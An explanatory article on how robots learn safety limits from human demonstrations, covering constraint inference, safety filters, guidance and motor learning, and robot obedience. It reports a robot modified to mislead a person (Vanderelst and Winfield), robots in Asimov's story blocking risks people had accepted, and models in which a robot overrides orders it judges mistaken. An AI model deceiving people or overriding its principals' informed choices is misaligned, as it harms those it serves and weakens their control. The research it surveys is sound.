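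One user gave 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into a marked position. The user missed grasps, bumped the shelf, dropped the box and pushed it too far, then tried again. A few runs never succeeded. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues kept every run and trained a neural network to predict the gripper's next position, a form of behaviour cloning.

The network then controlled a real robot, with a different gripper, box and friction from the virtual ones. It completed the shelf task in 80% of 20 attempts and the pushing task in 60% of 20, compared with 100% and 95% in the virtual room. When the gripper slid past the box without touching it, the robot tried again from a point nearer the box's centre. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues think the robot would rarely have finished a task without such corrections.

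They did not train a second network on error-free demonstrations, so they cannot say how much the mistakes contributed. Like DART's disturbances, the mistakes add examples of recovery to the data, but only when the person can still recover from them.

### Does someone have to cross a limit to teach it?

A robot that works near people must also learn which places or movements are off limits, and it can learn this from collisions. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) simulated a robot that moved to a target past a round obstacle. Some runs reached the target and others hit the obstacle. Each run had only one score, which did not show which moment of a failed run was to blame.

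The method gives every position a safety value $h$, which is negative where the position is dangerous. It requires $h$ to be high along successful runs and penalizes values above $-0.5$ along failed ones. If a position lies on both a failed run and a successful run with a score of 1, its value must be at least 1, so the method accepts the penalty and treats the position as safe. The last position before the crash stays negative because no successful run goes through it. The learned map put the danger where the obstacle was, but it was too cautious about one harmless area that few successful runs had covered.

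These results were preliminary, and the planned wheelchair tests had not yet been done. The method needs crashes, but the learner also got information about the hazard from successful runs, which were scored by their closest distance to the obstacle.

A robot can instead learn from what skilled people avoid. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) suggests that some form of imitation may be the only workable approach when nobody can define or simulate every way a robot might injure someone. If a skilled person takes a detour, the shorter way was probably forbidden. Constraint inference means working out unstated limits from such behaviour.

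Suppose a robot watches an experienced worker carry parts across a floor marked in squares. She starts at A2 and has to reach E2, moving one square at a time without diagonals. The numbers show the order in which she visits the squares:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | | 6 | 7 |
| **1** | | | | | |

Her route takes six moves, and the straight one takes four. If she wanted the shortest permitted route, a square on the straight one must be off limits. She walked through B2 and D2 herself, so it must be C2. The robot can infer this without anyone having stepped on C2.

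The same run doesn't show whether C1 is off limits, because the route below C2 is also six moves long and she might have chosen the upper one for no reason. If she had gone straight up to A3, walked along the top row and come down at E3, the hazard could have been in B2, C2, D2 or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. The usual approach is to choose the smallest set of limits that explains the behaviour, but a small set can leave out a real hazard.

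### When the demonstrator is wrong

The conclusion about C2 assumes that the worker knows about the limit, respects it and is good at finding short routes, and that the robot knows she wants a short route. If she went round C2 because the sun was in her eyes, the robot has learned a limit that does not exist.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose one square in ten is off limits, that the worker always avoids such squares, and that she makes a needless detour round a permitted square 5% of the time. After one detour, the probability that C2 is off limits is

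$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

If an operator makes needless detours 30% of the time, the probability that her detour reflects a real hazard is 0.27. Two independent detours by people who make needless ones 5% of the time raise that probability to 0.98, but detours that everyone copied from the same colleague are little more evidence than a single detour.

Inferring a limit that doesn't exist only wastes time, but missing a real one is more serious. Suppose C2 is off limits because a crane swings over it, and the worker forgets and walks through while the crane is elsewhere. The simplest version of the method treats every square an expert has visited as safe, so her mistake permanently marks C2 as safe. The same happens if a trainee who doesn't know about the crane walks through.

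A worker who routinely reaches into the press would likewise lead the robot to infer that the gap is safe. Constraint inference needs no dangerous trial, but it relies on the person being right, and the concern in the opening example is that the person is wrong.

### Learning limits from safe demonstrations

Robot arms move through continuous space, so researchers use the mathematics of shortest paths instead of counting squares. Like a taut string, a shortest path around an obstacle bends only where it touches the obstacle. Each point of contact lies on the edge of the forbidden region, and researchers can tell from the bend which way the edge faces.

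*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that chooses which demonstrations to request. The software keeps a statistical map of the limit that also records how uncertain the map is at each point. It finds the most uncertain place on the estimated edge and picks a start and a goal on either side, so that the shortest path between them should press against the edge there. It then asks for a demonstration and updates the map.

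In three simulated tasks with a wheeled robot, the map misclassified between 0% and 0.44% of the points checked. With randomly chosen starts and goals, the figure was between 0.9% and 5.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, the error fell from 5.8% to 0.8%, and none of these results required a violation.

However, a computer generated the simulated demonstrations by solving for the best path, so the demonstrator never slipped. A human teacher would be asked to demonstrate paths right along the edge of the hazard, because those are the informative ones. The software also required only a 55% estimated chance that a proposed start or goal was safe, and only 30% in some cases. That is acceptable if the demonstrator knows the limit and can refuse. At a press, the method would keep the operator's hand close to the gap for longer.

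Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, produce the forbidden examples in the computer instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The software learns from safe demonstrations how the robot moves in response to commands.
2. It takes short stretches of the expert's run, changes the commands at random, and predicts where the robot would have gone.
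3. It scores each altered run on the task, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
4. It keeps the altered runs that score better than the expert's and treats them as violations.
5. It trains a network to mark them as forbidden and the expert's runs as permitted.

The fourth step assumes that the expert's run is the best permitted run, so any better run must be forbidden. On the grid, the straight route through C2 is one of these better runs. This proves only that the altered run breaks the limit somewhere, but training raises the danger value along the whole stretch, so it can also mark harmless positions as dangerous.

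In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area the method learned overlapped with the true one by 71% on average, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The main rival method scored 43%, although it also had data that could contain violations. Across five simulated walking and running robots, the new method produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than that rival. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in a run of 1,000.

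In a simpler test, the software had to find the position beyond which the robot must not go. For a running robot it found −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For the four-legged robot it found −2.05 instead of −3, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu link the larger error to demonstrations that were further from the best possible run. This error happened to make the robot more cautious, since it ruled out ground that was actually allowed. The method also needs to know the task's scoring rule, which nobody writes down for most household or factory work.

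### Robots that saw only safe behaviour and were still unsafe

A robot can break a limit even when it has accurate information about it. In the maze tests, a planner that had the true map still broke the limit on up to 6% of steps, because the controller that followed its route cut across corners.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested several learners in four simulated tasks, such as driving a small vehicle to a goal past hazards. People gave 40 demonstrations per task by keyboard, none of which violated the safety limits. The learners then practised in the simulator with a score for the task but no information about the limits. Each run also had a safety cost, the total of its penalties for violations, which the learners could not see.

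The people had a cost of zero in every task, and every learner had a higher one. In the first task, a learner that ignored safety had a cost of 49, two methods designed to infer the limits had costs of about 63, and Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method had 34. The methods did better in a task where the only limit was a boundary. One of them reduced the cost there from 392 to 5 while matching the people's score. But in a task where the vehicle had to press buttons, the same method reduced the cost to 35 only by failing at the task.

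The learners were trying to earn points, so they had a reason to leave the demonstrated routes. Papadopoulos and Vouros also note that different sets of limits can explain the same demonstrations. More safe runs of the same kind would not show which set is right, just as repeating the walk along the top row would not distinguish B2 from C2.

A robot that only copies has no such incentive, but it can still stray from what it was shown. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) took two large robot models already trained on other data and trained them further on demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They set limits from these demonstrations. Each of the 12 arm joints had to stay between its lowest and highest positions in the data, and in a stricter version it also could not move faster than it had there. Every training example was therefore within the limits.

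They then measured the share of steps on which the trained robot kept to all the limits:

| Average share of safe steps | Position limits | Position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| First model (π0.5) | 51% | 48% |
| Second model (Fast-WAM) | 23% | 20% |

The tests used the same kinds of scenes as the training. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' fitting errors, randomness in how the models generate actions, and situations that drift away from the demonstrations.

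These figures sound worse than they are. A step counts as safe only if all 12 joints are in range. If each joint stayed in range on 95% of steps, independently of the others, all 12 would be in range on only 54% of steps. Several of the limits are zero, probably because a joint rests there, so a tiny error would count as a violation. The second model broke the limits more often but also completed more tasks, 83% compared with 75%. Most of these violations evidently did no damage in the simulator, and none of the limits concerned a person.

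Still, a model that fails to stay within a range that all its examples stayed within can't be relied on to avoid a hazard. Ma and colleagues added a kind of safety filter inside the model, which shortens any movement that would cross a limit. With it, every step stayed in range, and the robots completed about as many tasks as before. The filter needs limits, though, which Ma and colleagues set by hand or took from the extremes of the demonstrations. Limits taken from the extremes of a recording of the press worker would include the positions where her hand was in the gap.

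## A lander simulator that overrides unsafe commands

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, used a filter that gets its limits from a model of the machine and the positions of the obstacles instead of from demonstrations, and leaves the task to the person. They worked at Northwestern University and a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, and one use they had in mind was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the legs of a patient who is relearning to walk and must not fall.

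They tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, a small spacecraft with a main engine that holds it up and side thrusters that turn it. The lander is hard to fly because the main engine can't counteract gravity once the craft tips too far.

### The rule

The software first learns from data how the lander responds to commands. Then, throughout the flight, it computes the command that would best keep the lander upright, slow and away from the nearest obstacle. Flown by this safety controller alone, the lander would just hover in a safe spot.

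While the person flies, the software compares their command $u_h$ with the safe command $u_s$ and sends the lander a command $u$:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_s & \text{if the lander is too close to an obstacle} \\ u_h & \text{otherwise, if } u_h \cdot u_s \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Broad and colleagues used experiments to choose the distance that counts as too close. The dot product $u_h \cdot u_s$ is the product of the two main-engine settings plus the product of the two side-thruster settings. It is negative when the two commands push in broadly opposite directions.

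Suppose the safe command is 0.6 on the main engine and −0.5 on the side thrusters, which turns the lander left. If the person asks for 0.8 and 0.3, the dot product is 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33, and the software passes the whole command, including the slight turn the wrong way. If they ask for 0.1 and 0.8, the dot product is 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.34, so the software cuts both engines for that moment and the lander starts to fall. This is harmless only when the lander has enough room, which is presumably why a separate rule applies near obstacles.

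The machine has no information about the task, such as a destination or a list of possible ones, so it cannot infer the wrong destination. But it also cannot distinguish a good reason for flying close to an obstacle from a bad one, and it does not check whether the person's goal is mistaken.

### Twenty people and three scenes

Twenty people flew the lander with a game controller. The first scene had only the ground. In the second scene, circular obstacles crossed the screen one at a time at the lander's height. In the third, two fixed obstacles left a narrow gap. A flight succeeded if the lander crossed a line by any route without crashing.

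Each person made ten flights per scene with the filter and ten without, for a total of 60 flights per person. Half of the participants started with the filter and half without it. With the filter, 96.0% of flights were safe and successful, compared with 38.5% without it, and the filter helped in every scene.

| | Open scene | Moving obstacles | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, people who began unaided | 67% | 35% | 0% |
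| Unaided success, people who began with the filter | 77% | 44% | 18% |
| Average time of successful flights, unaided | 15.5 s | 18.6 s | 22.4 s |
| Average time of successful flights, with filter | 27.0 s | 30.0 s | 30.4 s |

In the narrow gap, people who began unaided failed all 100 of their attempts, while those who had first practised with the filter later succeeded alone in 18% of theirs. The difference was statistically significant only in the narrow gap. Broad and colleagues conclude that people learn under the filter and keep the skill without it. However, the group that practised with the filter had also made ten more flights in the same scene by then, so extra practice of any kind might explain some of the gain. A third group with two rounds of unaided practice would have settled this.

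### What the filter cost

Successful flights took between a third and three quarters longer with the filter. The safe command always favours slow, upright flight, so the filter probably blocked many commands to speed up or tilt even in open space. Some of the extra time improved how flights ended. Without the filter, a flight counted as a success even if the lander crossed the line tumbling, and successful flights ended 40 to 80 degrees from upright on average, compared with under 7 degrees with the filter.

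Broad and colleagues also trained a neural network by behaviour cloning on the successful flights made with the filter, then let the network fly in the person's place. With the filter on, all the flights they show avoided the obstacles, although they give no success rate. Without the filter, the network hit obstacles in the narrow gap. The safety controller had handled the near-collisions during the demonstrations, so the recordings contained few examples of a person recovering from them.

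Anyone who records such a session must also choose which commands the robot should copy. The person's commands include the errors the filter caught, while the commands that reached the lander include the filter's corrections. Broad and colleagues therefore keep the filter on in both phases and leave policies that don't need it to future work.

### What a blocked action leaves behind

Prevention has a more general cost, the hidden outcome, because the filter's log does not separate false alarms from prevented injuries.

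Suppose a filter at the press blocks every reach that it gives more than a 10% chance of injury, and that it has blocked 100 reaches so far. The numbers are invented:

| Predicted chance of injury | Reaches blocked | Injuries predicted | Injuries that would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% (average 20%) | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 30–70% (average 50%) | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| Over 70% (average 90%) | 20 | 18 | 15 |
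| Total | 100 | 43 | 20 |

No one at the factory sees the last column, so a manager might report 100 prevented injuries when 20 blocks prevented injuries and the other 80 were false alarms.

The 80 false alarms may still be worth accepting to prevent 20 injuries, since at ten seconds each they take up only about 13 minutes of work. But they harm the robot's learning. If its designers label every blocked reach as dangerous and retrain it, it learns that reaches in the top row always injure somebody, although only one in fifty would have. It also loses 80 demonstrations that might have shown a valid technique.

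Designers who adjust a filter only after accidents will also make it more and more cautious, until operators complain or find a way round it. They tighten it when it lets a dangerous reach through and somebody gets hurt, but no accident prompts them to loosen it when it blocks a harmless one.

### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to log the filter's prediction each time it blocks a command, along with the command the person gave and the one the machine carried out. In the table, the log would draw attention to the 50 reaches in the top row, where the filter's predictions were least certain, but it would not show that the predictions were too high.

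Near-miss distances can help with that. For every reach it allows, the filter predicts the closest distance between hand and machine, and the cameras measure the actual distance. If hands stay on average 4 cm farther away than predicted, a blocked reach with a predicted overlap of 2 cm would probably have missed the machine. This assumes the filter makes the same error on the reaches it blocks, which by design are unlike the ones it allows.

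People can also supply near misses on purpose. To avoid asking anyone to risk injury, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, had people move their arms around a stationary robot arm at distances that felt nearly dangerous. The software learned a boundary between those positions and the ones in ordinary demonstrations, and a filter kept the robot on the safe side. This is enough because the robot would have to pass through a nearly dangerous position before it could hurt anyone. In a food-cutting task on a real robot, the method removed every safety violation and completed 12.5% more of the task than ordinary learning from demonstration. However, the boundary records what people feel is dangerous, and Yang and colleagues accept that somebody may choose a large distance when the expected harm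 is low, which would lead the filter to give false alarms.

A third remedy is to replay the recording later. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, describe a filter for remotely controlled robots that never overrides the operator. It computes a safe command and pushes on the operator's control stick with a force proportional to the difference from their own command:

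$$F = k_f\,(u_s - u_h)$$

The system records the robot's state, the operator's command, the active limits, the force and the camera view. The operator then watches the replay and marks the force they would have preferred at a few moments. The software fills in the preferred forces between those moments and adjusts how strongly the filter reacts to distance and to closing speed. Because the recording contains everything the filter used, the software can recompute what the filter would have done with other settings.

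Designers could apply the same idea to blocked actions. In a simulator like the lander's, they could save the state at every override, then continue from there using the person's command instead. They would still have to guess the person's next command, just as they would have to guess whether the worker will pull her hand back. Zhang and Tron's replay has a similar limit, because the operator's recorded commands were partly reactions to the force felt at the time.

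Their filter does not hide the outcome when the operator pushes through the force, because the robot then obeys and the log records what happens. But the filter does not guarantee safety, so the method suits a drone near a wall better than a hand near a press.

### Newer filters for human operators

Engineers now use filters on machines far more complex than the lander. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a person who moved paper cups across a table by remotely controlling a humanoid robot. The person steered the robot's hand towards an obstacle, then repeated the motion three times, and each time the filter changed the command enough to avoid a collision. Four attempts with one obstacle are too few to show that the filter is reliable.

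The largest of these studies put 83 people in a car-racing simulator. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two filters with unassisted driving. The conventional one waits until the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash or a slide off the track, and then takes over completely. The new one acts earlier and more gently. It picks the command $u$ closest to the driver's own that satisfies

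$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the smallest safety margin the car would have from situation $x$ onwards if it drove as safely as possible, and $Q(x,u)$ is the same margin if the car first carries out $u$. Oh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.7, so each command has to preserve at least 70% of the margin. If the margin is 2 m, the next command must leave at least 1.4 m and the one after that at least 0.98 m, so the driver can approach the limit, but more and more slowly.

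The filter learned these margins from 12.8 million steps in the simulator, over more than three weeks. Oh and colleagues deliberately started many of its runs close to failure, for example at full throttle where a driver should brake. The filter therefore learned from dangerous trials, but none of them involved a person.

Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers, and felt more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter. The new filter changed commands less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on Oh and colleagues' scale) but intervened during more of the driving time (30.3% compared with 19.7%). A gentler filter may leave more outcomes hidden because it acts more often and earlier, when the danger is less certain.

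In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), operators steered a legged robot past obstacles with and without shared control. Shared control reduced their effort, but the study found no statistically significant gain in safety.

### Whether protection weakens the operator

A person who never has to correct an error may not learn how. According to the guidance hypothesis in research on human movement, people come to rely on a machine that physically guides their movements, and they learn less. *Learning a locomotor task* notes that there is little evidence that robotic guidance teaches people better than unaided practice. People also adapt to the guiding force, and *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* points out that this adaptation interferes with their performance once the force is gone.

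Garzás-Villar, Boersma and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning*, had 40 people swing a virtual pendulum to hit targets. Half trained with a robot that pushed their hand along a good path. After training, their error had fallen by about 28%, compared with 38% for those who trained without this guidance. One to three days later, the reductions were 31.5% and 39%. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so this is weak evidence that guidance does harm, and there is no sign that guidance helps.

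The kind of guidance may matter more. In *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks*, Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo (2021) used a similar pendulum and four groups of ten people. They suspected that guiding learners along a fixed path keeps them from varying their movements and exploring how the pendulum behaves. One group therefore got lighter help, which the software recalculated 80 times a second from each person's current hand position. All four groups improved their scores about equally, but only the group with lighter help learned to swing the pendulum away from its natural rhythm, a sign of better control.

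The trade-off with safety is clearer in driving. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, taught 30 people to race and another 30 to park in a simulator, with ten people per method. In one method, the car blended the driver's commands with an expert controller's, giving the controller's 80% of the weight. These drivers had few collisions but improved little at driving unaided. Racers who practised alone had many more collisions but improved their lap times most.

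A third method estimated where people did much better with help than without, and steered them into those situations to practise. Racers taught this way had about half as many collisions as those who practised alone, and improved their lap times about five times as much as the blended group. But they had only two practice laps, too few to show whether the skill lasts.

Oh and colleagues tested for the same effect by having everyone drive unaided at the end. Both groups that had used a filter became slower without it, while the unassisted group kept improving, but the differences were not significant.

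These results seem to contradict the lander study, where people who began with the filter did better alone. The learners' starting skill may explain the difference. Özen and colleagues cite earlier work in which guidance helped unskilled people and held back skilled ones. Nobody could fly the lander through the narrow gap without practice, and unaided practice teaches little if every attempt ends in a crash. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* found that a guiding joystick also helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair, possibly because it taught them when to begin a turn.

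Once people can do the task at all, errors may become useful. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* found that forces that made errors larger helped people learn to trace a curve. It also gives the opposing argument that learners may remember and repeat their errors, which is also a problem for a robot that clones unlabelled failures.

One compromise is to withdraw the help gradually as the person improves. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), drivers whose steering assistance was reduced as they improved became faster and more consistent than those who had full assistance throughout or none. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) chose one skill at a time for each driver to practise and let the car assist with the rest. In a study of 50 people, this taught racing better than practice alone.

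A trainer can gradually withdraw help with a task without withdrawing protection from injury. Automatic emergency braking leaves the steering to the driver and acts only when a crash is close. Likewise, a trainer at the press could phase out help with positioning the blank but keep the automatic stop that triggers when a hand is in the gap. The worker would still drop blanks and load them crookedly, and could learn from those mistakes.

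## Robots that must judge whether a person is mistaken

The lander's filter worked without any information about what the pilot wanted. A robot that should stop only its operator's mistakes, or learn from them, needs some information about what the operator wants so that it can recognise a mistake.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, believed until 2014 that nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes the example that changed his mind. Someone who isn't looking where they are going is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander will probably intervene, partly because the bystander can predict the fall. Winfield realised that a robot could make the same prediction with an ordinary robot simulator.

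### A robot that heads people off

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested this with wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck. One robot had to reach a goal without entering a "hole", an area of the floor whose position the researchers had given it. A second robot, standing in for a person, had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

The first robot carried a simulator of itself, the other robot and their surroundings, which Winfield calls a consequence engine. Every half second, the software went through four steps:

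1. It set the simulator to match the real positions of both robots.
2. It simulated about 30 possible next actions, and where the other robot would end up after each.
3. It scored each result for both robots, from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
4. If the stand-in was equally safe whatever the first robot did, the first robot could take any action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it had to take the action that was least dangerous for the stand-in.

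Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, give an example with four actions:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for stand-in | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Stand-in falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Stand-in falls into the hole |

Only a collision would keep the stand-in out of the hole, so the robot turns right. In practice the two robots did not collide, because the stand-in had its own obstacle avoidance and turned away when the first robot came close.

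When one stand-in was in danger, the robot kept it out of the hole every time. *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015), a feature in *Nature*, reports dozens of these runs. Winfield's team then added a second stand-in, timed so that the robot would detect both dangers at about the same time. In the 33 runs reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

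In those 14 runs the robot had time to save one of the stand-ins but reached neither, because it set off towards one and almost at once turned towards the other. The software made a fresh decision every half second and kept no record of the last one, so a small change in the positions could reverse its choice. Winfield and colleagues thought sticking to the first decision would be "just as bad". Engineers often solve this problem by having a machine change course only when the alternative is better by a clear margin, and that might have helped here. The team deliberately left out any rule about whom to save first, partly because they thought ethicists should write it.

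In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid and used software to check every possible sequence of events. They proved that a stand-in never fell in if the robot had detected that it was in danger and had a safe path to it. They could not prove that no stand-in ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the stand-in. The robot also could not detect danger until a stand-in had started to move. A robot at the press has the same problem, since the first sign of the worker's mistake is her hand moving towards the gap.

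In these experiments, the robot never worked out whether the stand-in was making a mistake. The designers had decided that beforehand by giving the hole a score of 10. The same robot would get in the way of an engineer climbing into a manhole to repair a cable.

To do better, the robot would need to predict what people are trying to do. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) gives the example of a person hurrying down a corridor with a package for room 221, where opening the door is dangerous. A robot that, like theirs, only extends her current path in a straight line would detect the danger late. If it could infer her destination, it could warn her while she was still in the corridor. Vanderelst and Winfield call a general model of human behaviour a daunting challenge, but think narrower models may be enough in places such as factories, where people have a limited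 set of goals.

### The same predictions, used to do harm

A robot that can predict what will hurt a person can also use that prediction against them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change is enough to make a robot do this. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. A humanoid robot stood in for the player and walked towards one of two buttons on the floor. It had no information about which button was right, but a second robot, the helper, did.

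About once a second, the helper's software inferred from the player's direction which button it was heading for. It then predicted the result of five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The software assumed that the player would always follow the helper's pointing arm. It scored each result by $d$, the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

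Suppose the buttons are 1 m apart and the player is heading for the wrong one. Then $q$ is about 0.08 if the helper does nothing ($d = 0$) and almost 1 if it points to the correct button ($d = 1$). The helper takes the action with the highest score, so it points. When the player was already heading for the correct button, the helper did not interfere.

Vanderelst and Winfield then put a minus sign in front of $q$. Doing nothing now scored −0.08 and pointing to the right button scored −1, so the helper let the player go wrong. When the player was heading for the right button, the helper pointed to the wrong one. In another version, the software scored the helper's own position instead of the player's, so the helper walked to the right button and ignored the player. Each version differed from the others by one line of code.

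This result led Winfield to change his mind again. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he warns of dishonest manufacturers, users or technicians who change the settings, and hackers, whom he considers the most serious threat. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but he doubts they would stop a determined attacker. He now questions whether anyone should build explicit ethical decisions into machines such as driverless cars.

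How much this matters for hazard avoidance depends on what the module can make the robot do. The helper could point and walk, so the reversed version could lead the player to a loss. If someone reversed a press filter that can only stop the arm, it would stop safe movements and let dangerous ones through. The worker would then be about as exposed as without a filter, or somewhat more if she had come to rely on it.

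### Asimov's robots and the accepted risk

Winfield's rule closely resembles the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Asimov explored what could go wrong with the second half in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947).

In the story, researchers at a space base work near radiation that is harmless if they leave soon enough. Their robots keep going in to pull them out. The researchers explain that they are safe, but the robots reply that somebody might forget to leave. Work stops, and stronger radiation destroys some of the robots as they rush in. The base therefore obtains a few robots with only the first half of the law, which forbids them to injure a person but does not require them to prevent harm.

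The robots' concern was reasonable, since even experienced people forget the time. But the robots treated a small chance of harm as certain, and so blocked a risk that the researchers understood and had accepted.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, objects that the shortened law does not even prevent robots from killing people. A robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go would not break the law, because at that moment the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the law would not require the robot to catch it.

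A learning robot could be in a similar position. Some hand-guided arms add motor power to the person's push. If such an arm helps the worker close the gap and then lets the motion continue as a dangerous trial, it has helped start the harm and then allowed it. A rule that forbids only the robot's own attacks would not cover this.

The base could instead have kept the robots' duty to prevent harm, but had them time each exposure and go in only when a researcher was close to the safe maximum. That would have protected forgetful researchers and left the others to work. This method only works for hazards that build up gradually towards a known limit, so it would not work for a press.

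### When disobedience helps and when it backfires

The researchers in the story wanted robots that would accept their decisions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot serves a person better by disobeying. They suggested that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

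In their model, a person gives a robot one order after another. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the robot has to infer how much weight the person gives to features such as speed, in this case from the orders. The person is imperfectly rational: they usually order the best action but sometimes order a worse one, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of ordering action $a$ is

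$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\beta}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's value to the person and $\beta$ measures how erratic they are. With two actions worth 1 and 0, a person with $\beta = 0.5$ orders the better one 88% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ it is 62%, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that the estimate ranks highest. They measure the difference by the autonomy advantage:

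$$\Delta = E\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

$R$ is the value to the person and $E$ is the average. An obedient robot always scores zero. If the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model of them is correct, the best estimating robot has an average score of at least zero in every round. In the long run it does as well as the person would if they never made errors, because it follows only their correct orders. The eventual gain is larger with a more erratic person but takes longer to reach, because each order reveals less about what the person wants.

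Suppose a robot carries parts for a worker who prefers either a careful route round a bench or a quick one past it. The preferred route is worth 1 to her and the other 0, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the robot starts with even odds on which she prefers. Each order multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in favour of the route she chose. If she orders the careful route five times and then the quick one, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that she prefers the careful route. The robot therefore treats the sixth order as an error and takes the careful route, which leaves her better off if the order was a slip.

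But she may have ordered the quick route because a colleague was bleeding and the robot was carrying the first-aid kit. If the robot's model has no feature for urgency, the robot overrides her correct order just as confidently.

Milli and colleagues found this effect in simulation. When the robot's model lacked features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often, and the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient one. They conclude that designers should give robots too many features rather than too few.

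A wrong estimate of $\beta$, which describes how erratic the person is, does less damage, at least for a robot that picks the weights under which the observed orders are most probable. Changing $\beta$ scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, so the robot still ranks actions in the same order. The theoretically best robot also uses prior beliefs about the weights, so a wrong $\beta$ can change what it does.

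They also propose a test for missing features. A single order can nearly always be the right one for some set of weights, so a robot that has seen only that order should nearly always agree with it. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have disobeyed each one if it had seen no others. If it would have disobeyed too often, it obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary estimating robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

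Obeying for ten rounds does little harm in a simulation where no order can injure anybody, but at the press, obeying one of those ten orders could crush a hand. The model also treats human errors as random, so they average out over many orders. But a worker who wrongly believes that the arm stops by itself will reach into the gap every time, and the robot will infer that she prefers to have her hand there.

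### What behaviour alone cannot show

More observation would not correct that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and very different pairs produce the same behaviour. Here are three explanations of a worker who reaches into the press:

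| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Her hand in the gap | Always the best action | Reaches in |
| Her hand out of the gap | Always the worst action | Reaches in |
| Nothing | By habit | Reaches in |

The three explanations predict the same behaviour from her in every situation, so more recordings would not show which is true. Yet a helpful robot should leave her alone if the first is true and stop her if the second is. The problem remains even if the observer can already predict her behaviour perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They also show that whatever the robot does, some preference that fits her behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

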